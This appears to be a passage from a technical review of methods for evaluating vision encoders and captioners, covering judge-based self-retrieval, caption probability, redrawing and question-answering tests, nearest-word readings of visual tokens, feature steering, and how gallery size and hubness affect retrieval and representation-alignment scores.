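Training on the judge's scores makes such errors more likely. When Gaur and colleagues extended the reward training from 20 to 100 passes through the data, Recall@1 among random images kept rising, by 7.9 points in all, while CIDEr fell by 15.4. CIDEr penalises correct details that the human captions leave out, so a lower score can be harmless. Dessì and colleagues, who introduced this method in 2023, considered the drop desirable for roughly that reason. But when Gaur and colleagues examined the captions,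 they found that the captioner increasingly invented attributes.

The 2018 result has a similar weakness, since the model that gave the reward also did the final ranking. Some of the gain was probably real, because METEOR, a text-overlap score that was not part of the reward, rose slightly, from 26.7 to 27.4. On TrueMatch, the best captioner of Gaur and colleagues, with 240 million parameters, found 67.7% of the images in sets of three, compared with 60.6% for Cambrian-1, a general-purpose model with 8 billion. It is harder to say how much of this lead is real, because only the smaller model was trained on rewards from CLIP.

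More recent evidence suggests that CLIP is also a poor judge of detailed captions. In *ITIScore*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 40,800 captions generated by ten models and compared them with automatic scores. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between the human ratings of relevance and a score based on CLIP's image-caption similarity was 0.20 for short captions and 0.10 for long ones. Choosing among images for one caption may be easier than grading captions of different images, so this doesn't show that CLIP's retrieval results are equally poor. But it is a reason to repeat the ranking of encoders with a second judge that wasn't used in training and has a different vision encoder. If the order changes, the first ranking depended partly on the choice of judge.

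### Do judges favour captions from their own model?

Large multimodal models, which accept both images and text, now often grade captions directly. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 of these models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and then grade all 54,000 captions, including their own.

A model might give its own captions high grades simply because they are good. Koyama and colleagues therefore standardised the grades twice, first for each judge, to make strict and lenient judges comparable, and then for each captioner, to remove differences in quality. The resulting score compares a judge's grade for a captioner with the grades that captioner received from the other judges. All 12 models graded their own captions above average on this measure, by 0.86 to 3.03 standard deviations when they had only the image and the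 caption. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave full marks to its own caption about beehives and a beekeeper, although the picture showed pieces of wood and no beekeeper. Most of the other judges graded that caption below their usual level.

The bias extended to related models. Four models built on Qwen gave one another 12 grades, 9 of which were above average. Koyama and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a model gives high grades to text it would be likely to write itself. This would also explain why it favors models that share its components or training data.

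They tested grading, not retrieval, and a general preference for a certain style should distort self-retrieval less. The judge in self-retrieval compares one caption with many images, so if the wording raised the score, it would do so for every image and leave the ranking unchanged. The preference could matter when an image is the query and the gallery mixes captions from several captioners. CLIP also doesn't calculate how probable a sentence is, so the proposed explanation doesn't apply to it directly.

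Shared visual errors are a greater risk. Suppose the captioner and the judge use the same vision encoder, and its embedding of a pile of wood resembles that of beehives. The caption will then mention beehives, the judge will score the photograph as a good match for "beehives", and the trial will succeed because of the mistake. Liu and colleagues used the same image encoder in their captioner and judge, so their test could not have detected such errors.

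### Ranking existing captions by their probability

A captioner can also rank captions that already exist, which requires no separate judge. For each caption in the gallery, the researcher computes how likely the captioner would be to write it for the image. The probability of a caption t with words w₁ to wₘ, given image x, is a product over its words:

P(t | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | w₁, x) × … × P(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁, x)

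A caption's probability is the product of its word probabilities. Nearly all of these are below 1, so each additional word lowers the product. A four-word caption whose words each have a probability of 0.5 gets 0.0625, while a ten-word caption whose words each have a probability of 0.6 gets only 0.006. The short caption scores about ten times higher, although each of its words is less likely. Averaging the logarithms of the word probabilities corrects for length.

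It doesn't correct for how common a sentence is. By Bayes' rule,

P(t | x) = P(t) × P(x | t) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every caption of a given image, but P(t), the probability of the sentence when the image is unknown, is not. Suppose the photograph shows a dalmatian on a beach, and the captioner gives these probabilities:

| Caption | With the image | Without the image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
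| "a dog on a beach" | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| "a dalmatian on a beach" | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |

Ranking by the first column puts the general caption on top, even if it belongs to another photograph. The image raised the probability of the dalmatian caption far more, so ranking by the ratio puts that caption first. A researcher who uses raw probabilities may therefore conclude that the encoder failed to capture the breed, when in fact the captioner gives ordinary sentences higher probabilities.

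The problem disappears when one caption ranks many images, because P(t) is the same for every image. Liu and colleagues note that Dai and Lin tested self-retrieval this way in 2017, ranking images by the probability of the generated caption. Scoring with the captioner itself avoids the blind spots of a second model, but it can't reveal the captioner's own visual errors.

### Redrawing the image

A caption gets credit in retrieval only for the details needed to distinguish its image from the others in the gallery. "A dog on a beach" is a perfect query if the gallery has only one such picture, even if it omits the dog's breed, the people in the background and the weather.

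ITIScore, the method of Xu and colleagues, doesn't depend on other images. Qwen-Image, an image generator, makes a new picture from the caption. A multimodal model then receives the original, the new picture and the caption, and a small network on top of it predicts how people would rate the caption. If the caption leaves out the breed, the generator has to fill one in and will often get it wrong. If the caption mentions a beekeeper who isn't in the original, the new picture is likely to include one. Retrieval could miss both errors if the rest of the caption was distinctive enough.

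For long captions, the best version reached a tau of 0.61 with human ratings of relevance and 0.62 with ratings of completeness, compared with about 0.10 on both for the CLIP-based score. However, Xu and colleagues had trained the best version's scoring network on human ratings from the same collection, while the CLIP-based score had no such training. Their tests without this training are a better measure of the redrawn picture's effect. In those tests, adding the picture raised agreement on relevance from 0.40 to 0.51. Agreement on completeness rose only from 0.43 to 0.45, so the picture helped less with omissions than one might expect.

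The result also depends on the image generator. Replacing Qwen-Image with FLUX.1 lowered the trained version's agreement on the relevance of short captions from 0.63 to 0.58. A generator can also hide an omission in a caption by correctly adding the missing detail, such as the sea when the caption mentions only a beach.

### Answering questions from the caption

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests captions with multiple-choice questions instead of a search. It has 33,027 questions about 657 images, roughly 50 per image, and the images include everyday photographs, documents, product pages and scenes for robots. A text-only language model answers the questions using only the generated caption. Yang and colleagues discarded questions that a language model could answer too often with neither the image nor a caption, which removes much of the benefit of guessing what is usually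 true.

The model can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption," except on yes/no questions. This separates omissions from errors, which retrieval can't do because both lower the right image's rank. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. With K ordinary options, "cannot answer" earns 1/K + 0.05, or 0.30 if there are four. That is slightly more than the 0.25 expected from a random guess, so a caption that leaves something out loses fewer points than one that leads to a wrong answer. The exam covers only what its writers thought to ask, and it relies on the text model to choose "cannot answer" when the caption doesn't contain the answer. With no caption, the chosen model did so about 93% of the time.

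Yang and colleagues also had the captioning models answer the same questions directly from the images. GPT-5 answered almost 98% correctly, about 9 points more than the text model did using GPT-5's captions. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a much smaller model, the difference was about 32 points. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored only 1.1 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5 when both answered from the images, but 17.2 points below when the text model answered from their captions. Judging these two models by their captions would greatly overestimate the difference in what they can get from an image.

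The same comparison can help with a frozen encoder if the attached language model can answer questions as well as write captions. If the model answers a question correctly from the image but its caption doesn't contain the answer, this suggests that the captioner omitted the detail. If the model answers incorrectly even with the image, the encoder may have lost the detail, or the language model may have failed to use it.

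## Can the nearest captions be read as a description of what is encoded?

A captioning model leaves things out, so a detail missing from its caption may still be in the embedding. Looking up the nearest texts avoids this problem because no model has to write anything. A researcher takes a vector, ranks a large collection of texts by their similarity to it and reads the top few as its meaning. The vector can come from a whole image, one patch or a single feature, which is a direction in the encoder's vector space that seems to represent one thing, such as stripes.

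The example with four images shows how easily the nearest caption can mislead. The picture of the dog in the snow was nearest to "dog on beach", just ahead of its own caption. Someone who read only the first caption would conclude that the encoder had mistaken snow for sand. Reading both suggests a safer conclusion, that the vector reflects a dog but doesn't clearly indicate the ground. If the gallery had contained only the two bus captions, the nearest would have been "red bus", with a similarity of only 0.11.

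### Looking up words in context

Two papers from 2026 apply this idea to patches inside a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. A projector turns each patch vector into a visual token, a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words and word fragments. The visual tokens then pass through the language model's layers together with the text.

The simplest place to look for its meaning is the language model's input vocabulary, where every word or fragment has one fixed vector. But a fixed vector can't reflect the sentence a word appears in. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, therefore compared visual tokens with words in context. Their method has five steps:

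1. Run 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, through the language model.
2. At eight of its layers, store the vectors of the words and fragments in these descriptions, with at most 20 contexts for each vocabulary entry.
3. Run an image through the vision-language model and take the vector of one visual token at some layer.
4. Compute its cosine similarity to every stored vector, from all eight layers, and keep the five highest.
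5. Return the five words with the descriptions they came from.

For a patch on a church tower, the search might return "clocks" from the description "stone tower with gold clocks". The language model processes text from left to right, so the stored vector for "clocks" also reflects the tower and the gold, but not anything that comes after "clocks".

Krojer and colleagues tried this on 15 vision-language models. Six were existing models, and they built the other nine by connecting three language models to three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) and training only the projector. For each model they sampled 100 patches and gave GPT-5 the five words for each patch, along with the image and a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. GPT-5 judged a patch interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image.

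On average, GPT-5 accepted 68% of visual tokens, compared with 32% with the input vocabulary and 24% with LogitLens, an older method based on the output vocabulary. The output vocabulary serves to predict the next word, which can distort the reading. LogitLens gave "potato" for a patch that showed the printed word "couch".

The 68% applies to single words. GPT-5 didn't receive the descriptions, because with full sentences it tended to find connections that might not exist. Krojer and colleagues checked themselves whether the context helped, using 50 results that GPT-5 had already accepted. The preceding words improved the description in 32 cases, made no difference in 14 and were misleading in 4.

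### How many would pass by accident?

A share of 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how often an arbitrary list of words would pass. The rules are lenient, since one word in five is enough and it doesn't have to describe the patch. GPT-5 applied the rules much as the researchers did, agreeing with their verdicts in 84.4% of 1,020 cases, but that agreement doesn't measure how often arbitrary words would pass. Krojer and colleagues report no test in which the judge received words retrieved for random vectors or for a different image. They also didn't repeat the evaluation with a second model as judge, which would be useful because model judges have biases.

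Some of their other experiments give a rough idea of the answer. All four versions below connect CLIP's vision encoder to the language model OLMo:

| Projector | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| After 100 steps of caption training | 11.7% |
| After training to answer only "top" or "bottom" | 38.1% |
| After full caption training, single matrix | 72.1% |
| After full caption training, three layers | 72.3% |

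In the first row, the projector had barely begun to learn, and Krojer and colleagues call the result near-random. In the second, the model had learned only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. The words that passed were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", which fit many patches. Nearly 40% of tokens can therefore pass with words that reveal very little about the image. The results after caption training are well above that, so generous judging alone doesn't explain them, but the share of tokens with informative words is probably below 68%.

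All four rows use the same frozen CLIP encoder, so the low shares in the first two come from the projector. The success of the single matrix suggests that CLIP's output already had most of the structure that makes these words retrievable.

Individual words are less reliable than the overall share. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the projector with a different random seed, the share hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest words were the same. The replacements were similar in meaning, so it's better to read a list for what its words have in common. For example, "tower", "steeple" and "belfry" together are good evidence for some kind of tower but weak evidence for a belfry.

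A high share of passing tokens doesn't imply rich detail either. The models with DINOv2 wrote much worse captions than those with CLIP or SigLIP, averaging 4.4 out of 10 compared with 6.8, yet their visual tokens passed about as often. DINOv2's vectors may contain details that the frozen language models couldn't put into captions. Or the details may be missing and the test may be too coarse to show it, since one relevant word is enough to pass.

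### Looking up vocabulary entries

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, searched the input vocabulary with a method they call EmbedLens. It uses the same calculation as the vocabulary search that scored 32% above, but they combined it with a different kind of test. They first grouped the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model with a CLIP encoder, by their similarity to one another, and found three kinds:

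- **Sink tokens** are almost identical in every image. Their nearest vocabulary entries are fragments such as "igh" and "jav".
- **Dead tokens**, about 30% of the total, are also highly repetitive across images. Their nearest entries are mostly punctuation and partial syllables.
- **Alive tokens**, about 60%, differ from image to image and lie closer to the vectors of words.

Fan and colleagues then checked whether the tokens with meaningless lists mattered. Removing the dead tokens raised LLaVA-1.5's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. Removing the sink tokens made almost no difference. In this model, then, the tokens with meaningless lists contributed little. The proportions don't carry over to the newer Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL, which showed no such repetitive groups.

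Even the alive tokens can rarely be read as the name of what they depict. On COCO images, Fan and colleagues took the visual tokens inside the box annotators drew around each object and looked for the object's label among the nearest vocabulary entries. They found it for about 2% of the tokens at the language model's input and about 10% after its seventh layer.

### Why the two searches disagree

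The methods can give very different results for the same token. In one randomly chosen example from Krojer and colleagues, comparing the token with words in context gave "framed pencil sketch on wall", while the nearest vocabulary entries were "There", "div" and "-cut".

Some of the gap between 68% and 10% comes from how matches are scored. If a patch on a dog's ear retrieves "fur", it counts as wrong when only the label "dog" is accepted, but as correct when a judge accepts any related word.

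The nearest matches also depend on which reference vectors are searched. Visual tokens at the language model's input were closest to word vectors from its middle layers, often the eighth or sixteenth, where a word's vector already reflects its context. Fan and colleagues also found that alive tokens match the middle layers better than the input. A search of the input vocabulary therefore compares visual tokens with word vectors they resemble less than those from the middle layers.

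The nearest entries in the input vocabulary are a poor guide to meaning, even for words. Shanbhag and colleagues looked up the neighbours of ordinary words such as "car" and "ocean" in the vocabulary of PaliGemma, another vision-language model. The closest entries were variants of the same word, followed by fragments such as "pz" and "pq", with no true synonyms. A list of fragments near a visual token is therefore weak evidence that the token carries no meaning.

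How well the vocabulary search works also depends on the language model. With the same three vision encoders, GPT-5 accepted between 34% and 62% of tokens when the language model was OLMo, but less than 20% when it was Qwen2. Someone who had tested only Qwen2 might have blamed the vision encoders. Results were more even with words in context, mostly between 60% and 85% across the nine combinations, although two of the larger existing models reached only 33% to 35%.

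The opposite disagreement is also possible. A dead token has no image-specific content, but a search of words in context could still return "background" for it, and the judge might accept that. The two papers didn't compare their results token by token, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Some text is always nearest

A ranking always has a first place, so a search can't return "none of these". It is possible to estimate how similar the nearest text would be if the vector meant nothing. For a random vector of d numbers and N reference vectors spread evenly in all directions, the highest cosine is roughly

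highest cosine ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

With d = 4,096 and a few million references, this is about 0.09. Adding references raises it slowly. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so the actual level for a meaningless vector may be much higher and has to be measured for each model.

In two of the combinations with CLIP, the similarity between a visual token and its nearest word tended to fall in one of two ranges, 0.15 to 0.2 or 0.35 to 0.4. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the lower group may come from backgrounds and other patches with little content. With a cut-off between the groups, the search could return no word when nothing fits, but the cut-off would have to be set separately for each model, and some combinations showed only one group.

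Retrieving the same text repeatedly does not show that the text describes what is encoded. The sink tokens in LLaVA-1.5 retrieve "igh" or "jav" in image after image only because their vectors hardly change.

The search is also limited to what the corpus contains. Visual Genome describes everyday scenes, so a medical scan would still retrieve everyday words. Nouns make up 45% to 50% of the words retrieved, but Krojer and colleagues caution that this may reflect how people describe regions of a photograph more than what the visual tokens encode.

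The researchers tested whether descriptions outside the corpus could match 20 visual tokens more closely. In each of six rounds, GPT-4o wrote variations on a token's five nearest descriptions, and the researchers kept the variations closest to the token. This produced a closer description for 17 of the 20 tokens. One token's best match changed from "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof", with a similarity of 0.415, to "grand arched beige building", with 0.463. The token's vector was the same, but a reader of the first description would have concluded that it encoded a peaked roof. For 7 of the 20 tokens, the final nearest word differed from the one ranked first in the original corpus.

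Using a random 1% of the stored vectors lowered the accepted share only from 71.6% to 67.3% in three of the combinations, which shows that the method doesn't need millions of texts. But the smaller samples came from the same descriptions of the same kinds of photographs, and Krojer and colleagues didn't test a different existing collection, so the results don't show whether another corpus would give the same reading.

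### Steering a language model instead

A researcher can also obtain a description without searching a corpus. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2026) does this for features in the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct each patch vector from a few directions, here 25 out of 8,192.

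The usual way to explain such a feature is to collect the images that activate it most and ask a vision-language model what they have in common. Steering starts from a blank white image. At one layer of the vision encoder, it adds the feature's direction w to the vector h at every position,

h → h + αw

where α sets the strength. The language model then describes the "highlighted element" in the image as if it were there.

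Ferrando and colleagues compared steering with explanations based on the top five images, and with a combination that steers the encoder while it processes those five images. To test an explanation, they had an image generator draw pictures from it and measured how strongly the feature responded. The score is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so guessing gives 0.5:

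| Vision encoder and layer | Steering | Top five images | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

These figures are for top images with a heatmap over the active regions. Steering alone did worst and the combination best, and the order was the same when the researchers masked the inactive regions instead. But at the later layer of Gemma 3, steering alone gave the explanations that best matched the regions where the feature was active.

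Steering can also avoid a mistake that comes from relying on top images. The images that most activate a feature for branches may nearly all contain birds, so the feature can be mistaken for one about birds. For one such feature, the top images led to the explanation "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. For 125 of 300 InternVL3 features, steering gave an explanation about the background, while the top images with heatmaps gave one about an animal. The researchers had selected the features because the two methods differed most on them, so the count doesn't measure how common the mistake is. Lists of captions can mislead in the same way, since captions that mention branches often mention birds too.

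Of the three papers, this one most directly tests whether meaningless vectors also get convincing explanations. On 1,000 features, real directions scored 0.691, random vectors of the same length 0.439 and permuted feature directions 0.448. The explanations therefore depend on the feature and not only on the prompt. A second measure, CLIP's similarity between the explanation and the feature's top images, was nearly the same for real directions (0.186) and random ones (0.179), so someone who relied on CLIP alone could have mistaken an explanation of noise for a good one.

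A language model always generates some explanation, just as a search always returns some nearest text. Given the blank image without steering, the largest version of Gemma 3 described a stylised bird in flight, although the two smaller versions correctly described white space. Explanations from steering also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters while the vision encoder stayed the same, so a vague explanation may be due to the language model.

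### Does the model use what the list names?

A nearby word shows that two vectors are similar, but the model may not rely on that similarity. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their readings affect what a model does. Steering gives better evidence, because adding a feature's direction changes the description. But it adds the direction everywhere on a white image, at a strength chosen to produce good explanations, so it shows what the feature can do rather than what it does in an ordinary photograph.

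The nearest word is also not a full substitute for the visual token. Shanbhag and colleagues picked eight words from each image's caption and replaced the visual token most similar to each word with that word's vector. The model's attention to those positions increased. They argue that the meaning stayed the same and that the change from image to text caused the increase. Another possible explanation is that the words were poor matches for the tokens, since they paired them using the same kind of similarity that is in question here.

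The list may also omit information the model has. Fan and colleagues drew small objects and characters that each fitted into a single patch, then asked the model about them. It recognised six objects and also got the colour and number right for five of them. The nearest words to such a patch could all be names for the object, with none for its colour or number.

But the colour may have come from other patches. In one image, the model correctly answered that a digit 9 was green, although no word related to green was near the digit's visual token at any layer. When Fan and colleagues recoloured the digit blue, the model still answered "green". When they instead changed the colour around the digit, the answer changed. The model had been using the surrounding patches, which a list of the words nearest the digit's own patch could not have revealed.

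## How much does the result depend on the gallery?

A retrieval score depends on the gallery, just as the words nearest to a visual token depend on which texts the search covers. In the four-image example, the picture of the dog in the snow was a miss because "dog on beach" was slightly more similar to it than its own caption. If "dog on beach" is removed from the gallery, the picture becomes a hit with the same encoders, because the next wrong caption, "red bus", is far less similar to it.

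### Size and density

A gallery's size is the number of items in it, and its density is how close the nearest wrong items lie to the query. A large gallery is not necessarily dense. Deleting "red bus" would not have improved the snow picture's rank, and adding a thousand captions about bridges would probably not have changed it, but adding one about a dog on an icy lake might have.

A simple model shows the effect of size. Suppose that, for a given image, a share p of all the captions one might collect would score higher than the correct one. If the researcher draws N wrong captions at random, then

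P(correct caption ranks first) = (1 − p)ᴺ

average rank of the correct caption = 1 + pN

If each wrong caption has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of outscoring the correct one, the correct caption has a 90% chance of ranking first among 1,000 wrong captions, 61% among 5,000 and 8% among 25,000. Real images differ in p, so an average score falls more gradually. The correct caption's rank grows roughly in proportion to the gallery, which suggests that comparisons between galleries from the same source would be fairer if the cutoff grew in proportion too. For example, Recall@10 among 1,000 captions is about as demanding as Recall@50 among 5,000.

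The similarity of the images in a gallery can matter more than their number. In the self-retrieval test by Gaur and colleagues, every captioner did worse among three similar images than among 100 random ones, even though a random guess is far more likely to be correct in the smaller gallery.

### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured how mutual k-NN overlap changes as the gallery grows. They compared the vision encoder DINOv2 with OpenLlama, a language model trained only on text. The queries were always the same 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. The gallery consisted first of those pairs, then of 1 million Wikipedia pairs, and finally of 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of images and texts from the web. The researchers removed the duplicates they could detect from the larger galleries. The smallest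 and largest galleries gave these results:

| Gallery | Share of gallery in ten neighbours | Overlap, k = 10 | Overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 1% | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.00007% | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In the largest gallery, the two models agreed on less than 1% of their ten nearest neighbours, still far above the chance rate of less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that chance is the wrong comparison for a claim that two models represent the world the same way, since identical representations would agree at any gallery size.

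The overlap stayed roughly the same when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the gallery (k = n/100). The researchers compared about 10 neighbours in the smallest gallery, 10,000 in the middle one and 150,000 in the largest.

The overlap falls as the gallery grows because the nearest neighbours get closer. When the gallery grew from 1,024 to 1 million pairs, the average similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.799 to 0.906 in DINOv2's embeddings, and the average for captions in OpenLlama's embeddings rose from 0.502 to 0.757. A gallery of 1,024 may contain only one other car, and both models will then rank it first because nothing else is closer. Among a million pairs, the nearest image may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption mentions the same model of car. Both are good matches, but they belong to different pairs, so the overlap is zero.

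Koepke and colleagues tested whether any two models would disagree in such a large gallery by comparing models of the same modality, using k = 1 and up to 1 million pairs. Two sizes of OpenLlama had an overlap of 0.59 to 0.62 at every gallery size, and two sizes of DINOv2 had 0.35 to 0.45. As the gallery grew, overlap within a modality at most halved, while overlap between images and captions fell to about a fiftieth. Two sizes of DINOv2 arrange close neighbours in fairly similar ways, but the caption embeddings arrange them differently, so the low image-text score in a dense gallery doesn't mean that DINOv2 fails to capture fine detail.

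The step from 1 million to 15 million changes the gallery's source as well as its size, so its effect can't be attributed to either one alone. But the overlap had already dropped within the Wikipedia data, where only the size changed. The drop also persisted when the researchers chose the best layers again for each gallery, used a larger DINOv2 or replaced OpenLlama with other language models. Longer captions raised the overlap, but it still fell as the gallery grew.

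Their tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, show that a small gallery can be dense too. With one image per class and captions written by Gemini, the average similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour was 0.928 in OpenLlama's embeddings, compared with 0.757 for a million Wikipedia captions. Gemini's uniform style may account for some of the difference.

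The effect of a larger gallery depends on which items are added, and adding similar ones can even raise agreement. Pairs of vision encoders had overlaps of 0.48 to 0.68 when the gallery held one ImageNet image per class, and 0.73 to 0.82 when it held twenty. With twenty, an image's ten nearest neighbors could all come from the image's own class, so agreement no longer depended on which other class each encoder ranked next.

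### Do better models converge?

These experiments are part of a dispute that began in 2024, when Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from images or from text. Much of the evidence came from tests on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs with k = 10, where better language models overlapped more with vision encoders.

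Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can score higher by chance on some measures. For overlap, the chance level stays at about 0.01 here, however large the models are. For CKA, it depends on the models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after a random shuffle as

expected CKA = √(d₁d₂) / (n − 1)

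where d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensions of the two sets of embeddings, roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially. On 1,024 pairs, two sets with an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.1 after shuffling, and two sets with 400 would score about 0.4. A larger gallery lowers this chance level.

The number of layers matters as well. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models provide more layer pairs, so the highest score is more likely to be high by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure they call calibration:

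1. Compute the score for the correctly paired images and captions. If the published score will be the highest over all layers, use that.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same new order for every layer, and repeat the whole computation. Do this many times, for instance 200.
3. Find the threshold τ that marks the top 5% of the scores.
4. Rescale the original score s:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

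A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect agreement remains 1. For example, if s = 0.135 and the threshold is 0.02, the calibrated score is 0.117.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, keeping the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and k = 10. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement or in the distances between neighbours.

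Calibration removes the score that two unrelated models would get, but not the score that two models would get by agreeing only on broad subjects. An encoder that can only tell dogs from buses will easily score above shuffled captions, so calibration doesn't correct for a sparse gallery. It also changes little in a large gallery, where chance overlap is already nearly zero.

Koepke and colleagues similarly argue that the nearest ten neighbours out of 1,024, or 1% of the gallery, form a coarse neighbourhood, so the "local" agreement that survives calibration is agreement about broad categories. In the gallery of 1 million pairs, the link between a language model's ability and its overlap with DINOv2 disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = n/100, when each list held 10,000 neighbours.

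Shi and colleagues agree that the ratio of k to the gallery size sets the scale of the comparison. If k stays at 10 while the gallery grows, the tenth neighbour lies closer to the query, and the score compares the models over shorter distances. They attribute the collapse in overlap at least partly to this change. On their account, the overlap of 0.135 among 1,024 pairs and the overlap of 0.008 among 15 million measure agreement at different scales, so neither is a correction of the other. This seems right, but it doesn't weaken the case against fine-grained convergence, which concerns agreement over short distances.

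They have a stronger objection to the result for CKA. When calibration uses the highest score over all layers, they expect the threshold to follow the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that gave the highest real score. For example, if a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10 and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the order reverses. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall arrangements converge.

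Another attempt to measure the overall arrangement uses minimum spanning trees. Such a tree connects all the items while keeping the total length of the links as small as possible, and two models are alike if their trees share many links. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that all 204 model pairs shared significantly more links than chance would produce, and presents this as evidence of global convergence. But every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the measure mostly repeats the overlap at k = 1.

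Whether a trend appears can also depend on the collection. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 older language models from the 2024 study and tested it on 36 newer ones, using the Wikipedia pairs. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than their average did. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst and colleagues kept 1,024 pairs and k = 10 but changed the source of the pairs. The correlation between overlap with DINOv3 and performance on the MMLU exam was 0.46 for the Wikipedia pairs and 0.66 for DOCCI, which has careful descriptions. They conclude that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. However, their galleries were small, so this doesn't establish agreement on fine detail.

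### Captions that rank high for everything

A few items can also distort the results for a whole gallery. In the four-image example, "dog on beach" ranks first for two pictures and "dog in snow" for none. In a large gallery, a few captions may rank near the top for hundreds of images, which is called hubness.

One cause is easy to see from the similarities. For M images with vectors u₁ to u_M, the average similarity of a caption v to all of them is

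(1/M) Σ uᵢ · v = ū · v

where ū is the average image vector. A caption that lies close to this average starts with an advantage for a typical image, regardless of what the image shows. The same can happen to images when captions are the queries.

A correction lowers the scores of gallery items that are similar to many queries. The inverted softmax does this by dividing an item's score for one query by the sum of its scores for all queries:

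s′(q, g) = exp(β s(q, g)) / Σ exp(β s(q′, g))

Here q is the query, g the gallery item, and the sum runs over all queries q′. The constant β determines how strongly small differences in similarity count. With β = 100 and the four images as queries, the two dog pictures get these corrected scores:

| Image | "dog on beach" | "dog in snow" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on beach | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Dog in snow | 0.27 | 0.88 |

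The snow picture now ranks its own caption first, and Recall@1 rises from 75% to 100%. But the correction works only because the beach picture is also among the queries. The beach picture matches "dog on beach" slightly better than the snow picture does, which lowers the snow picture's score for that caption. If the researcher removes the beach picture from the queries but keeps its caption in the gallery, the snow picture ranks "dog on beach" first again. So the snow picture's result depends on which other images the researcher tests.

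The researcher can avoid this by collecting a separate bank of queries in advance, measuring how similar each gallery item is to them, and lowering the scores of items that match too many. QB-Norm, short for querybank normalisation, takes this approach.

*Whispers from the Neighbors* (Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri, 2026) compared the corrections on six frozen dual encoders, using captions to search 2,500 COCO images. QB-Norm, with a bank of captions from other COCO images, raised Recall@1 by 1.7 to 2.1 points (from 54.6% to 56.3% for SigLIP). On Flickr30K, QB-Norm lowered Recall@1 by up to 1.4 points, perhaps because the bank still consisted of COCO captions.

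The inverted softmax and a related method, the dual softmax, raised Recall@1 on COCO by 7.4 to 10.0 points. Both normalise over the test queries, and in this test each image was the correct answer to exactly one query. An image that matches one caption very well is therefore unlikely to be the answer to another, and both methods exploit this. In an ordinary image search, the same image may be a good answer to many queries or to none, so Vo and colleagues treat the larger gains only as a reference.

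As with the correction for the modality gap, a gain from a separate query bank suggests that the embeddings already held the needed information. A gain from normalising over the test queries is harder to interpret because some of it comes from the design of the benchmark. When comparing vision encoders, it's best to also report the uncorrected score and state which queries the correction used.

### What to report about the gallery

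A Recall@10 of 80% is hard to interpret without the gallery's size and source. It also helps to report K as a share of the gallery. Ten images are 1% of a 1,000-image gallery but 0.2% of a 5,000-image one, so an encoder can rank a much larger share of the smaller gallery above the correct image and still succeed. For overlap, the corresponding figure is k/n.

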